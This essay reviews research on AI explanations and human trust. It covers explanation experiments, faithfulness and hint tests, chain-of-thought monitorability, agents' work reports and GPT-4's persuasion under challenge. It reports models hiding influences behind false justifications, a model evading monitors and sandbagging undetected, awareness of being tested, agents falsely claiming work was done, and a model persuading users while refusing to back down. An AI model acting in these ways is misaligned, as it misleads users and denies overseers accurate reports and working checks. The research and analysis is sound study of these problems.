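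They may have meant the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which rose from 53 to 58 percent with the one-sided argument. But the results section has no significance tests, and each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgments. With samples that small, two groups typically differ by around 7 points by chance. Only the increase in accepting right answers, about 15 points for both the trace and the one-sided argument, is clearly larger than that. On this evidence, explanations made people more willing to believe right answers, but it is unclear whether they also made people more willing to believe wrong ones.

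People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, compared with 56.5 percent for the trace, even though the argument came from a model that had not produced the answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. Palod and colleagues note that most answers whose traces people found unhelpful were wrong, so an unconvincing trace may be a useful warning.

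Two-sided arguments may also make some people's judgments worse. Among participants who said beforehand that they knew the answer to a problem, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent of the time for those who read both sides. Few participants said they knew the answer, so the gap could be chance, but a fluent case against a right answer could plausibly lead a knowledgeable person to reject it.

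### When the system is usually right

Palod and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both made the AI wrong half the time so that indiscriminate trust would show up as errors. This is a sensible way to study the question, but it makes accepting the AI's answers look worse than it would be with a more accurate system.

Suppose the groups in the table had judged an AI that was right 90 percent of the time and had kept the same acceptance rates. Out of 100 answers, people who read the one-sided argument would accept about 67 right ones and 6 wrong ones, while people who read both sides would accept about 61 right ones and 5 wrong ones. If rejecting a wrong answer also counts as a correct judgment, the one-sided group would make about 72 correct judgments and the two-sided group about 66. The two-sided version would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did roughly six times as much harm as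 rejecting a right one, which could easily be true for a drug dose but is unlikely for a film recommendation. Real users would probably trust a more accurate system more, so the calculation shows only how the ranking depends on the error rate.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants read a short table of facts about a person and predicted either whether that person earned more than a certain income or whether that person would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was correct about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also read a narrative explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

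Accuracy was about the same in all four conditions. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral narrative than when it came alone, but more persuasive wording did not increase reliance further. The somewhat persuasive narrative had a weaker effect that fell short of the usual significance threshold. The increase seemed to tail off with the extremely persuasive narrative, perhaps because participants found the style unconvincing. They also took much longer with that version.

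Accuracy did not rise even though people followed a mostly correct model more often. If they had accepted 5 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions, accuracy would have gone up by only about 2 points, which the experiment could easily have missed. An exploratory analysis also suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. People who saw only the prediction were better at sensing when to ignore it. This would be a loss of sensitivity as well as an increase in bias, but the researchers did not preregister this comparison, and it needs repeating. They also generated narratives with newer models and, after comparing the texts, did not expect a different outcome.

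### Decisions without an answer key

Many real decisions have no correct answer to check them against. MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social ventures, let researchers run a field experiment on 48 entries to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, made 3,002 decisions about whether an entry should go on to the next round. They worked alone in one condition, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry in another, and saw both the recommendation and its written rationale in a third.

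The researchers have published several accounts of this experiment, which disagree on some points. An early version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reported that evaluators with either form of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. On objective criteria, which evaluators could check against the application, the rationale made no difference. On subjective criteria, both experts and non-experts followed GPT-4's recommendations 12 points more often when a rationale came with them. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* presented the version with rationales as particularly effective, partly because people followed it more, which is a benefit only if the recommendations were good.

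*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations increased reliance on the AI without improving decisions. Evaluators who saw an AI recommendation, with or without a rationale, outperformed those who worked alone, but the rationale brought no further improvement and may have led people to reject promising, unconventional entries. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an August 2026 account by the software consultancy Okoone of what is evidently the same experiment, goes further. It claims that the bare recommendation brought evaluators closer to the verdicts of four experts and that adding a rationale removed that improvement.

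In the conference version, Lane and colleagues write that evaluators with AI were "19% more likely" to agree with its recommendations. The working-paper abstract, which the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care reposted in August 2025, gives the increase as 19 percentage points. Okoone reports that agreement was 54 percent among people who worked alone and never saw the recommendation, and about 75 percent among those who saw it. Percentage points are probably correct, because a 19 percent increase on 54 would give only 64 percent, while 19 points would give 73.

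The accounts also differ on overrides, where an evaluator went against the model. In the early version, when the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, people who clicked more around the recommendation were more likely to override it, especially if they had a rationale. Okoone and iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* both report that rationales suppressed "productive overrides", meaning correct rejections of flawed recommendations. Both findings could be true. The early result counts all overrides, while the later one counts only correct ones. The early result also need not mean that the rationale prompted the disagreement, since someone who already disagrees with a recommendation will click around to find grounds for saying so. A UMass seminar announcement for the early version already gives the total of 3,002 decisions, so the later version seems to be a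 reanalysis of the same data.

The most dependable result is that a rationale made people more likely to accept the model's verdict on matters of judgment. The claim that it made their decisions worse is less certain, because those decisions were about unproven ideas and were scored by agreement with a small panel of experts. The strongest version of the claim also comes from second-hand reports.

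### Knowledge that only the reader has

A person who checks an AI often knows something that the AI does not. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how seeing the AI's reasoning affects people's use of that knowledge. Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the AI saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the most weight in the formula for the correct decision. The AI did not have that rating, and the researchers told participants so. For each candidate, participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. One group saw none of the AI's reasoning, another saw a short version, and a third saw a long version.

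Once they had the extra rating, people who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent for those who saw the short reasoning and 81.7 percent for those who saw the long one. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 points with the short reasoning and 15.0 points with the long one. People who saw reasoning still used the extra rating, but slightly less, and the length of the reasoning made little difference.

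The accuracy figures measure improvement from the first 20 candidates to the next 20, but the researchers say that reasoning had already brought modest accuracy gains when people and the AI had the same information. Some of the smaller improvement may therefore come from a better start. The agreement figures avoid this problem because they compare the groups over the same phase. In that phase the reasoning contained nothing about the factor that mattered most, yet people who saw it agreed with the AI more often. The 4-point gap is not large, but people were in a good position to resist the AI because they had just decided for themselves and knew exactly what it was missing.

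### Logic problems and picture puzzles

Explanations have also helped by a wide margin. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten questions from the law-school admission test, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Six of the answers were right and four were wrong. One group of 20 saw only the answers. The other three groups of 20 also saw ChatGPT's explanation, a human expert's explanation, or ChatGPT's stated probability for each option.

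Students who read the model's explanations got 72.5 percent of the questions right, compared with 48.5 percent for those who saw only its answer, 55.5 percent for those with expert explanations, and 47 percent for those with probabilities. The explanations helped whether the model was right or wrong. When it was right, students agreed with it 89.2 percent of the time, up from 62.5 percent with the bare answer. When it was wrong, they found the correct answer 47.5 percent of the time, up from 27.5 percent. This last measure is strict because it doesn't count a student who rejected the model's wrong answer but picked another wrong one as a success.

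The group given the model's explanations was also the only one to beat the model alone, which would have scored 60 percent. Researchers who study explanations have often hoped for this result but seldom seen it. A stronger bias toward accepting answers cannot explain it, since someone who accepted every answer would also have scored 60 percent.

The result needs repeating, because the groups were small and all ten questions came from one test. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from errors, which suggests a copying mistake. Still, the 24-point gap in accuracy is large enough to take seriously, and even here students left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

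In the same project, explanations helped much less with visual puzzles. Twenty-seven students had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes, choosing among eight options. They answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 percent alone to 49.8 percent with the answer, and was 48.8 percent with the explanation added. Their confidence stayed flat when they saw the answer but rose when they read or saw the explanation, even though their accuracy didn't improve.

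A larger experiment with 100 students compared several forms of help on these puzzles. Unaided students scored 24.6 percent, and students who saw the AI's answer did far better, but no form of additional information improved on the answer alone. Students who read the model's explanations recovered from its errors least often, 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for those who saw probabilities. However, the difference among the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and these two groups saw answers from different models. The evidence that explanations did not help with the puzzles is therefore stronger than the evidence that they hurt.

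### The cost of checking

Explanations may help in some tasks and not in others because they don't always make an output easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit of being right, and accept it unchecked when the effort isn't worth it. In its five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit from a maze. Whether they accepted wrong suggestions depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. An explanation reduced overreliance if it made checking substantially easier than solving the maze unaided. People had little reason to use an explanation that was as hard to follow as the maze was to solve.

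This fits the contrast in Cohen and colleagues' work. A law-school question has a short passage and four candidate answers, so a reader can check whether a sentence of the explanation follows from the passage. To check a verbal explanation of a picture puzzle, the reader has to turn the words back into shapes, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar.

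Their experiments cannot isolate that cause, though, because the tasks differed in other ways. The law-school explanations came from a newer model than the puzzle explanations. The researchers also asked the model to explain only its best choice for the puzzles, but to write a sentence or two on each of the four options for the law-school questions. A student whose model had chosen wrongly therefore also had a short comment on the correct answer, which makes the law-school explanations resemble Palod and colleagues' two-sided arguments. The benefit might come from that wider coverage, and a picture puzzle with comments on every option might have shown it too.

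Kim and colleagues' data allow a closer test, because three of their twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves and were very easy to check. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. People accepted wrong answers 83.3 percent of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7 percent when it contradicted itself. The account correctly predicts this drop, but most people still accepted the answers with contradictory explanations, so making an answer easy to check does not help people who don't think to check it.

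Links to sources also made checking easier. When Theta gave no explanation, links reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 percent and raised acceptance of right ones from 67.2 to 73.4 percent. Sensitivity rose from −0.33 to 0.15, the largest improvement in the experiment, while bias fell slightly. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had links but didn't open them. People who open links may be more careful to begin with, so the links probably account for only part of that gap. The links were also unusually good, since the researchers found them real and relevant. Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers back to 76.9 percent, undoing most of the reduction.

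Lane and colleagues' early results fit this pattern. The rationale moved evaluators by 12 points on subjective criteria, which they could not verify from any document, but had no effect on objective criteria, which they could check against the application. Marusich and colleagues' task resembled the subjective case, because nobody can verify from a table of facts that a particular student will pass, however good the explanation.

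The effort of checking explains less well why explanations increase acceptance of wrong answers. If an explanation does not make checking easier, people should treat the answer as they would have without it, but Kim and colleagues' participants accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when explanations were given. Some wrote that they had gone against Theta because it gave no explanation, and one said that the lack of one made the answer "too hard to trust". They seem to have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence before considering its content. That reaction would raise acceptance bias regardless of how much effort checking took.

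The hiring experiment is the hardest result for this account to explain. Participants did not need to check the AI's reasoning, because they had the missing rating and had already made a decision with it, and using it took the same effort whether or not they saw any reasoning. Reading the reasoning still drew them towards the AI. An explanation of two weaker factors may hold a reader's attention on those factors, so that the stronger one counts for less. Chen, Gao and Liang did not measure attention, so this is a guess. Researchers could test it by showing participants reasoning that names the missing rating but draws no conclusion about it.

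## Do the explanations describe what the system really did?

People who accept an answer more readily because it comes with reasons are assuming that the reasons are connected to how the system reached it. Cockpit designers build in that connection. Normally, the software state that stops the autothrottle from controlling airspeed also makes the panel show HOLD. The panel can still be wrong, for instance if a data link fails, or incomplete, like the dashboard in Degani's car.

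When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model generates the reply the same way it generated the answer, by continuing the text so far, which now includes the answer. The reply may describe how the model produced the answer, but nothing in the process guarantees that it does.

### One mistake behind both the error and the explanation

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a session in which an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors. The agent filtered out everything except a summary line showing that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. It took this to mean there were no errors and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same line when it has found problems.

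If the user had asked the agent whether it was sure, it would probably have misread the same line again and given a clear reason for a false conclusion. The misreading causes both the error and the explanation, so the explanation's agreement with the report is weak evidence that the report is right. Running Biome again without the filter would have been an independent check, because the full output does not depend on how the agent reads the summary.

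Made-up figures illustrate the difference between an independent check and a convincing explanation. An agent makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are right. An independent instrument confirms 95 percent of the right claims and, because instruments sometimes fail, 10 percent of the wrong ones. That gives 855 right claims and 10 wrong ones, so a user who relies only on confirmed claims is wrong about once in 87. If the user instead has no instrument and relies on every claim the agent can explain convincingly, the result depends on how often it can do so. If it can for 95 percent of the right claims and 80 percent of the wrong ones, the user accepts 855 right claims and 80 wrong ones, or about one error in 12. With no check at all, the rate would be one in 10.

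This can happen in cockpits too, since any explanation from the 737 MAX's software would have relied on the same faulty sensor as its actions did.

### Traces, summaries and explanations written afterwards

A faithful explanation states the factors that produced the answer, even if the model only guessed. An explanation can also be sound but unfaithful, as when a model copies an answer and then writes a valid proof of it.

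Palod and colleagues compared traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations, which relate to the answer in different ways. The trace is part of the model's input when it generates the answer, so it can influence the result, though it may still leave out things that mattered. A summary may omit the step where the reasoning went wrong. A post-hoc explanation is generated after the answer, so it cannot have helped produce it.

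In most commercial chatbots, the "thinking" shown above an answer is a summary of the model's reasoning trace, which is itself an account of what the model did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models display a commentary separate from the text the model works through, and Palod and colleagues suspect that the commentary may be a justification written afterwards. They also review work showing that a trace can lead to the right answer without making sense to a human reader.

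### Planting a hint

Researchers can't simply look up which factors produced a model's answer, so they test its explanations by adding a factor themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, since nothing else changed. They then check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

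If a hint changes 40 answers out of 200 and the model mentions it in 10 of those 40, the score is 25 percent. The other 160 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them. Models give slightly different answers from one run to the next, so a few of the 40 switches may be due to chance. Unless the researchers correct for this, the test makes the model look a little less faithful than it is.

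*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that a model's explanation can leave out something that influenced its answer. In one test, the researchers rearranged the worked examples before a question so that the right option was always (A). The models shifted towards (A) and wrote plausible reasons for it without mentioning the pattern.

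Those models wrote out their reasoning only when the prompt called for it. In April 2025 researchers at Anthropic, Claude's developer, tested two newer models trained to write out long reasoning before answering. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In another experiment the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

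In a paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected to the scoring. They showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. So the 25 and 39 percent figures probably underestimate how often a trace reflects what went into the answer. Leaving out the hint still matters to a user, who would trust option C less after learning that a stray remark had prompted it.

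### Can anyone still read the reasoning?

Recent work has focused on a more practical property called monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, especially whether it is misbehaving. The observer is usually another model, because agents produce far more text than people could read. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that traces in human language give developers a chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They expected monitoring to miss some cases and warned that developers' own design decisions could remove this opportunity.

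In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning traces contained. This was fairly reassuring, because a model that can't shape its trace would have trouble keeping incriminating material out of it.

Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could control its trace better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack quotes the Astra system card as calling the decrease "substantial". *Astra is hard to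 monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes another passage from the card that reports decreases on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests.

OpenAI noted that the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra better behaved than Sol overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the flags came partly from monitors that read traces, a model whose traces reveal less would get fewer flags for the same conduct.

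Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly so that more of the computation can happen between one written word and the next. Several safety researchers told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

Later results suggest the same. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, studied two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without writing a trace, and how well it can control its trace. The first matters because a model that can solve a problem silently need not reveal how. Better text prediction and some changes of architecture improved silent reasoning, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text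 written by other models could increase control. OpenAI called both measures imperfect but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. On 2 December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, based on the institute's own pre-release tests.

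Traces still reveal things that models' answers don't. Exame describes a November study in which OpenAI searched the traces of six models for remarks that the model might be in a test. Depending on the model, such remarks appeared in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one evaluation, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of sampled sessions in which people used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for real work. The difference makes good behaviour in an evaluation weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

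### Agents' reports of their own work

A user who hands a job to an agent often reads only the closing report, not the trace or the log of commands. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 public software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find places where a developer had corrected the agent or objected to something it did. A second pass with the same model discarded nearly half of these because the logs did not support them, which left 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of those and judged 93 percent genuine.

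In 22.58 percent of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, typically by claiming that something was finished, tested or working when it was not. That is about 3,640 misreports, so fewer than 18 percent of the sessions contained one that a developer caught and complained about. The method can't count misreports that nobody noticed or that a developer fixed without comment, so the true number of misreports is almost certainly higher.

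Misreports appeared in a growing share of episodes over time, while the overall rate of episodes per developer message fell. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. The share could also have grown because other errors were disappearing faster. When they analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the increase was not statistically significant in either group. Misreports are more common on the command line, and most command-line sessions came in the later months. The figures therefore don't show that agents have become less honest about their work.

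In 90.5 percent of all episodes, including those with other kinds of error, the developer lost only effort and trust. Of the 1,504 episodes whose resolution is visible in the log, the agent corrected itself in only 3 percent and acted after the developer complained in 91 percent. The low rate of self-correction fits the idea of a shared cause, since an agent whose report rests on a misreading has no reason to check again.

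Yang and colleagues looked more closely at part of the same data, starting with cases where a user had challenged an agent's report and the agent had conceded. An agent's admission is also generated text, so they checked each disputed claim against the session record and excluded 56 claims that they could not settle from it. They sorted the remaining 339 into four categories, and a claim could belong to more than one.

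| Problem with the claim | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after 225 tests had passed but the work had gone to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 open tasks on a list that held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | One audio component named as the cause of a silence, though no test had isolated it |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | A new version "deployed and healthy", when the health check concerned an older one |

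The agents invented little in these examples. The 225 tests did pass, and the older version was healthy, but neither fact established what the agent claimed. Such errors are hard to catch because a reader who looks for supporting evidence will find some.

To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues took one report from each session in a separate random sample. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more. They do not present this as a rate for all coding agents. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, some unsupported claims may have been true, and some errors were trivial.

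Agents also misreport their work outside programming. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded runs in which agents handled simulated customer-service requests. A program compared the final state of the database with the correct one, whatever the agent had written. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those (about 36 percent of failures and 6 percent of all runs), the agent told the customer in its closing message that the job was done. This happened in 45 percent of failures on airline tasks and 47 percent on retail tasks, but only 3 percent on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check whether the fix had worked. Advani thinks this check may explain the difference, but one such setting is too few to be sure.

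### Descriptions of code changes

Agents look far more accurate in other studies. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 agent-written pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes with a written description. They found a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7 percent, with rates of 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot and 0.4 percent for Devin. Among 432 mismatched or partly mismatched descriptions that people classified by hand, the most common fault, at 45.4 percent, was claiming changes the agent had not made.

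Measured against human judgments, the score found about 55 percent of the real mismatches, and about 74 percent of those it flagged were real. Correcting for the missed and wrongly flagged requests gives a mismatch rate of roughly 2.4 percent, although the correction is rough because the checked sample was not a simple random one. Reviewers accepted 28.3 percent of the clearly mismatched requests and 80 percent of the others. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of the rejected requests were probably just unfinished, and the lower acceptance rate may not mean that reviewers detected false claims.

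Comparisons with human programmers also favour the agents or show little difference. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used software to score how closely descriptions match the code in meaning. Agents scored 0.94 and people 0.93 on one measure, and 0.83 and 0.78 on another. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests written by agents with 6,618 written by people. The agents' descriptions of individual steps matched the code slightly better (0.72 against 0.68), but their summaries of whole requests matched the steps slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88).

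Rates of 2 percent and 37 percent can both be right because the studies measured different things. Gong and colleagues scored descriptions on whether their length suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of file they mention really changed, and whether their wording fits the type of task. Similarity software mostly detects whether two texts are about the same thing. An agent that edits the login code and writes "fixed the login bug" would do well on these measures even if the bug remains. Yang and colleagues instead checked whether the record supported the claimed result. On this evidence, agents are usually right about which code they changed but much less reliable about whether the change worked.

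### Using a second model as the judge

People can't check every report, so many developers have another model do it. This judge is independent only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the first model for the same reason. Advani tested five models as judges of the customer-service runs, with several prompts, and in one condition gave them the correct task specification. Advani measured AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65. The judges rated runs that contained wording such as "successfully" as more complete, whatever the outcome. A simple statistical program trained on word frequencies in labelled runs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

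Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether prose explanations helped readers judge a program's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. A standard method calculated how far each input had pushed a forecast up or down, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned these numbers into short narratives. The same two models then acted as judges, standing in for non-expert readers. Across five tasks, the narratives never improved the judges' accuracy. When estimating how far off a forecast was, judges were right 41.7 percent of the time with the numbers alone and 39.2 percent with a narrative added, a difference well within chance. The narratives made judges worse at flagging forecasts based on inputs unlike those the program had learned from. These results are direct evidence about automated monitors but only suggestive about human readers.

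The UK's AI Security Institute found an even larger effect in a simulation. Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as a monitor, missed 19 percent of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation, and 51 percent when it also received the full reasoning trace. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor the reason for the drop in detection, so it is too early to generalise from the figures. The institute warned that models from one family may have similar blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full traces only with OpenAI models, which the institute believes made its evaluations less effective.

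### The value of an unfaithful explanation

Explanations can still be useful. Some are arguments, such as a proof or a reading of a legal passage, which a reader can judge without knowing how the model arrived at them. The students in Cohen and colleagues' study may have benefited from ChatGPT's comments on law-school questions in this way, even if the comments had nothing to do with how it chose its answers. Other explanations, including most of what agents report, are testimony about events, such as "I ran the tests and they passed". A reader can't check testimony from the text alone, so its value depends entirely on whether it is true.

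Traces also expose errors. According to Exame, experiments presented at the machine-learning conference ICML found that reading the trace helped monitors identify problems they missed when they saw only a model's actions. Finding a mistake in a trace is good evidence that the model made one, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

A system's report of what it did can be checked if there is a log to compare it with. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, that breaks a report into separate claims and compares each with the commands and results that came before it. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87 percent of those that people had marked as unfaithful, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 60 percent when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims in the report, even though it could search the same log. The detector sometimes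 required too much proof. In one case, it flagged the claim that an installation had created a certain file because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards, although the file had been missing beforehand and the installation had succeeded.

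## What happens when a user challenges the system and it argues back?

A user who doubts a system's report and has no log to check it against will usually ask the system about it. The older literature contains little on this because a pilot can't question an autopilot. At most, cockpit automation could repeat an action, as MCAS did when it pushed the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. A language model replies in prose, and its reply can remove the user's doubt whether or not the doubt was justified.

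### Four replies to one doubt

Suppose an assistant has written that a supplier raised its prices by 12 percent last year, and the user asks whether that is right. The assistant might open the old and new price lists and show that the main item went from £50 to £56. This is new evidence, and the user can quickly see whether it supports the claim.

The assistant might instead restate its case more forcefully, adding paragraphs on inflation, shipping costs and competitors' prices. These details are consistent with a 12 percent rise but don't show that one happened. The user has to read more without becoming any more likely to find an error.

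When a user challenges a figure, the assistant may reply only that it has double-checked and the figure is correct. It could just as easily say this about a wrong figure, so the reply gives the user no evidence that the figure is right, but the user may stop checking anyway. The assistant might also apologise and lower a correct 12 percent to 8. The user then has a wrong figure, thinks they have caught a mistake, and is unlikely to look again.

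Only the price lists come from outside the model. The other replies draw on text that already contained the 12 percent figure, so they are weak evidence for or against it. When a user asks an agent to check its own code and the agent rereads it, the result is similarly weak evidence about whether the code is correct.

### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick studied what happens when professionals try to validate a model's work, as Walsh describes in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, written for MIT's business school. Seventy-two Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

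In many of their prompts, consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify a suggestion. At first it responded with more statistics supporting its original conclusion. If they pushed further, it also apologized, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but it kept the same conclusion. As the questions continued, it used a wider mix of persuasive tactics.

The researchers sorted the tactics into Aristotle's three types of appeal. Appeals to credibility (ethos) included prominently displayed calculations and apologies that minimized an error or shifted the blame, as in "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data". Appeals to logic (logos) included comparisons and precise-looking figures. Appeals to emotion (pathos) included agreeing with the consultant and describing the work as something "we" were doing. A summary of the researchers' article, MIT Sloan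 Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, adds that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgment.

In most of these replies, GPT-4 restated its position more forcefully and added reassurance. It could apologise, tell the consultant "You are correct in your assessment", and still recommend the same brand. A consultant who read only the tone would conclude that the challenge had worked, because people normally apologise when they have changed their minds.

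The study shows how GPT-4 replied, but it is much weaker evidence that the replies persuaded anyone. Walsh does not report how often consultants accepted bad advice, and describes no comparison group that received neutral replies to its challenges. Randazzo told Walsh that users are either persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. This is plausible, but the reported counts of tactics cannot establish it. It is also unclear whether pushing harder caused the stronger defence. Consultants who got a satisfactory answer presumably stopped asking, so the long exchanges would mostly involve people who were still unconvinced.

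Another weakness of the coding is that it would also count a correct answer with a good supporting calculation as an appeal to logic. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Aristotle's headings don't separate the two. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, doubted that the business case had a correct answer. He also pointed out that the model was the 2023 version of GPT-4, and that a student might defend an answer in the same way if a professor attacked it.

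Accounts of the sample size also differ. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article, gives 244 consultants instead of 72. The smaller figure may count only those who tried to validate the output.

A better test would be to plant an error in a model's answer and let people challenge it. The experimenters would choose at random whether the model replied with evidence, repeated its argument or conceded, and then count how many people still rejected the answer.

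### Out-arguing the champions

We have better evidence on how persuasive models can be when instructed to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with a model about something neutral.

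The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and the models moved it another 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the model would have written at any point in their old conversations. The models still moved opinion 4.1 points further than the debaters did.

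In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with a model or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

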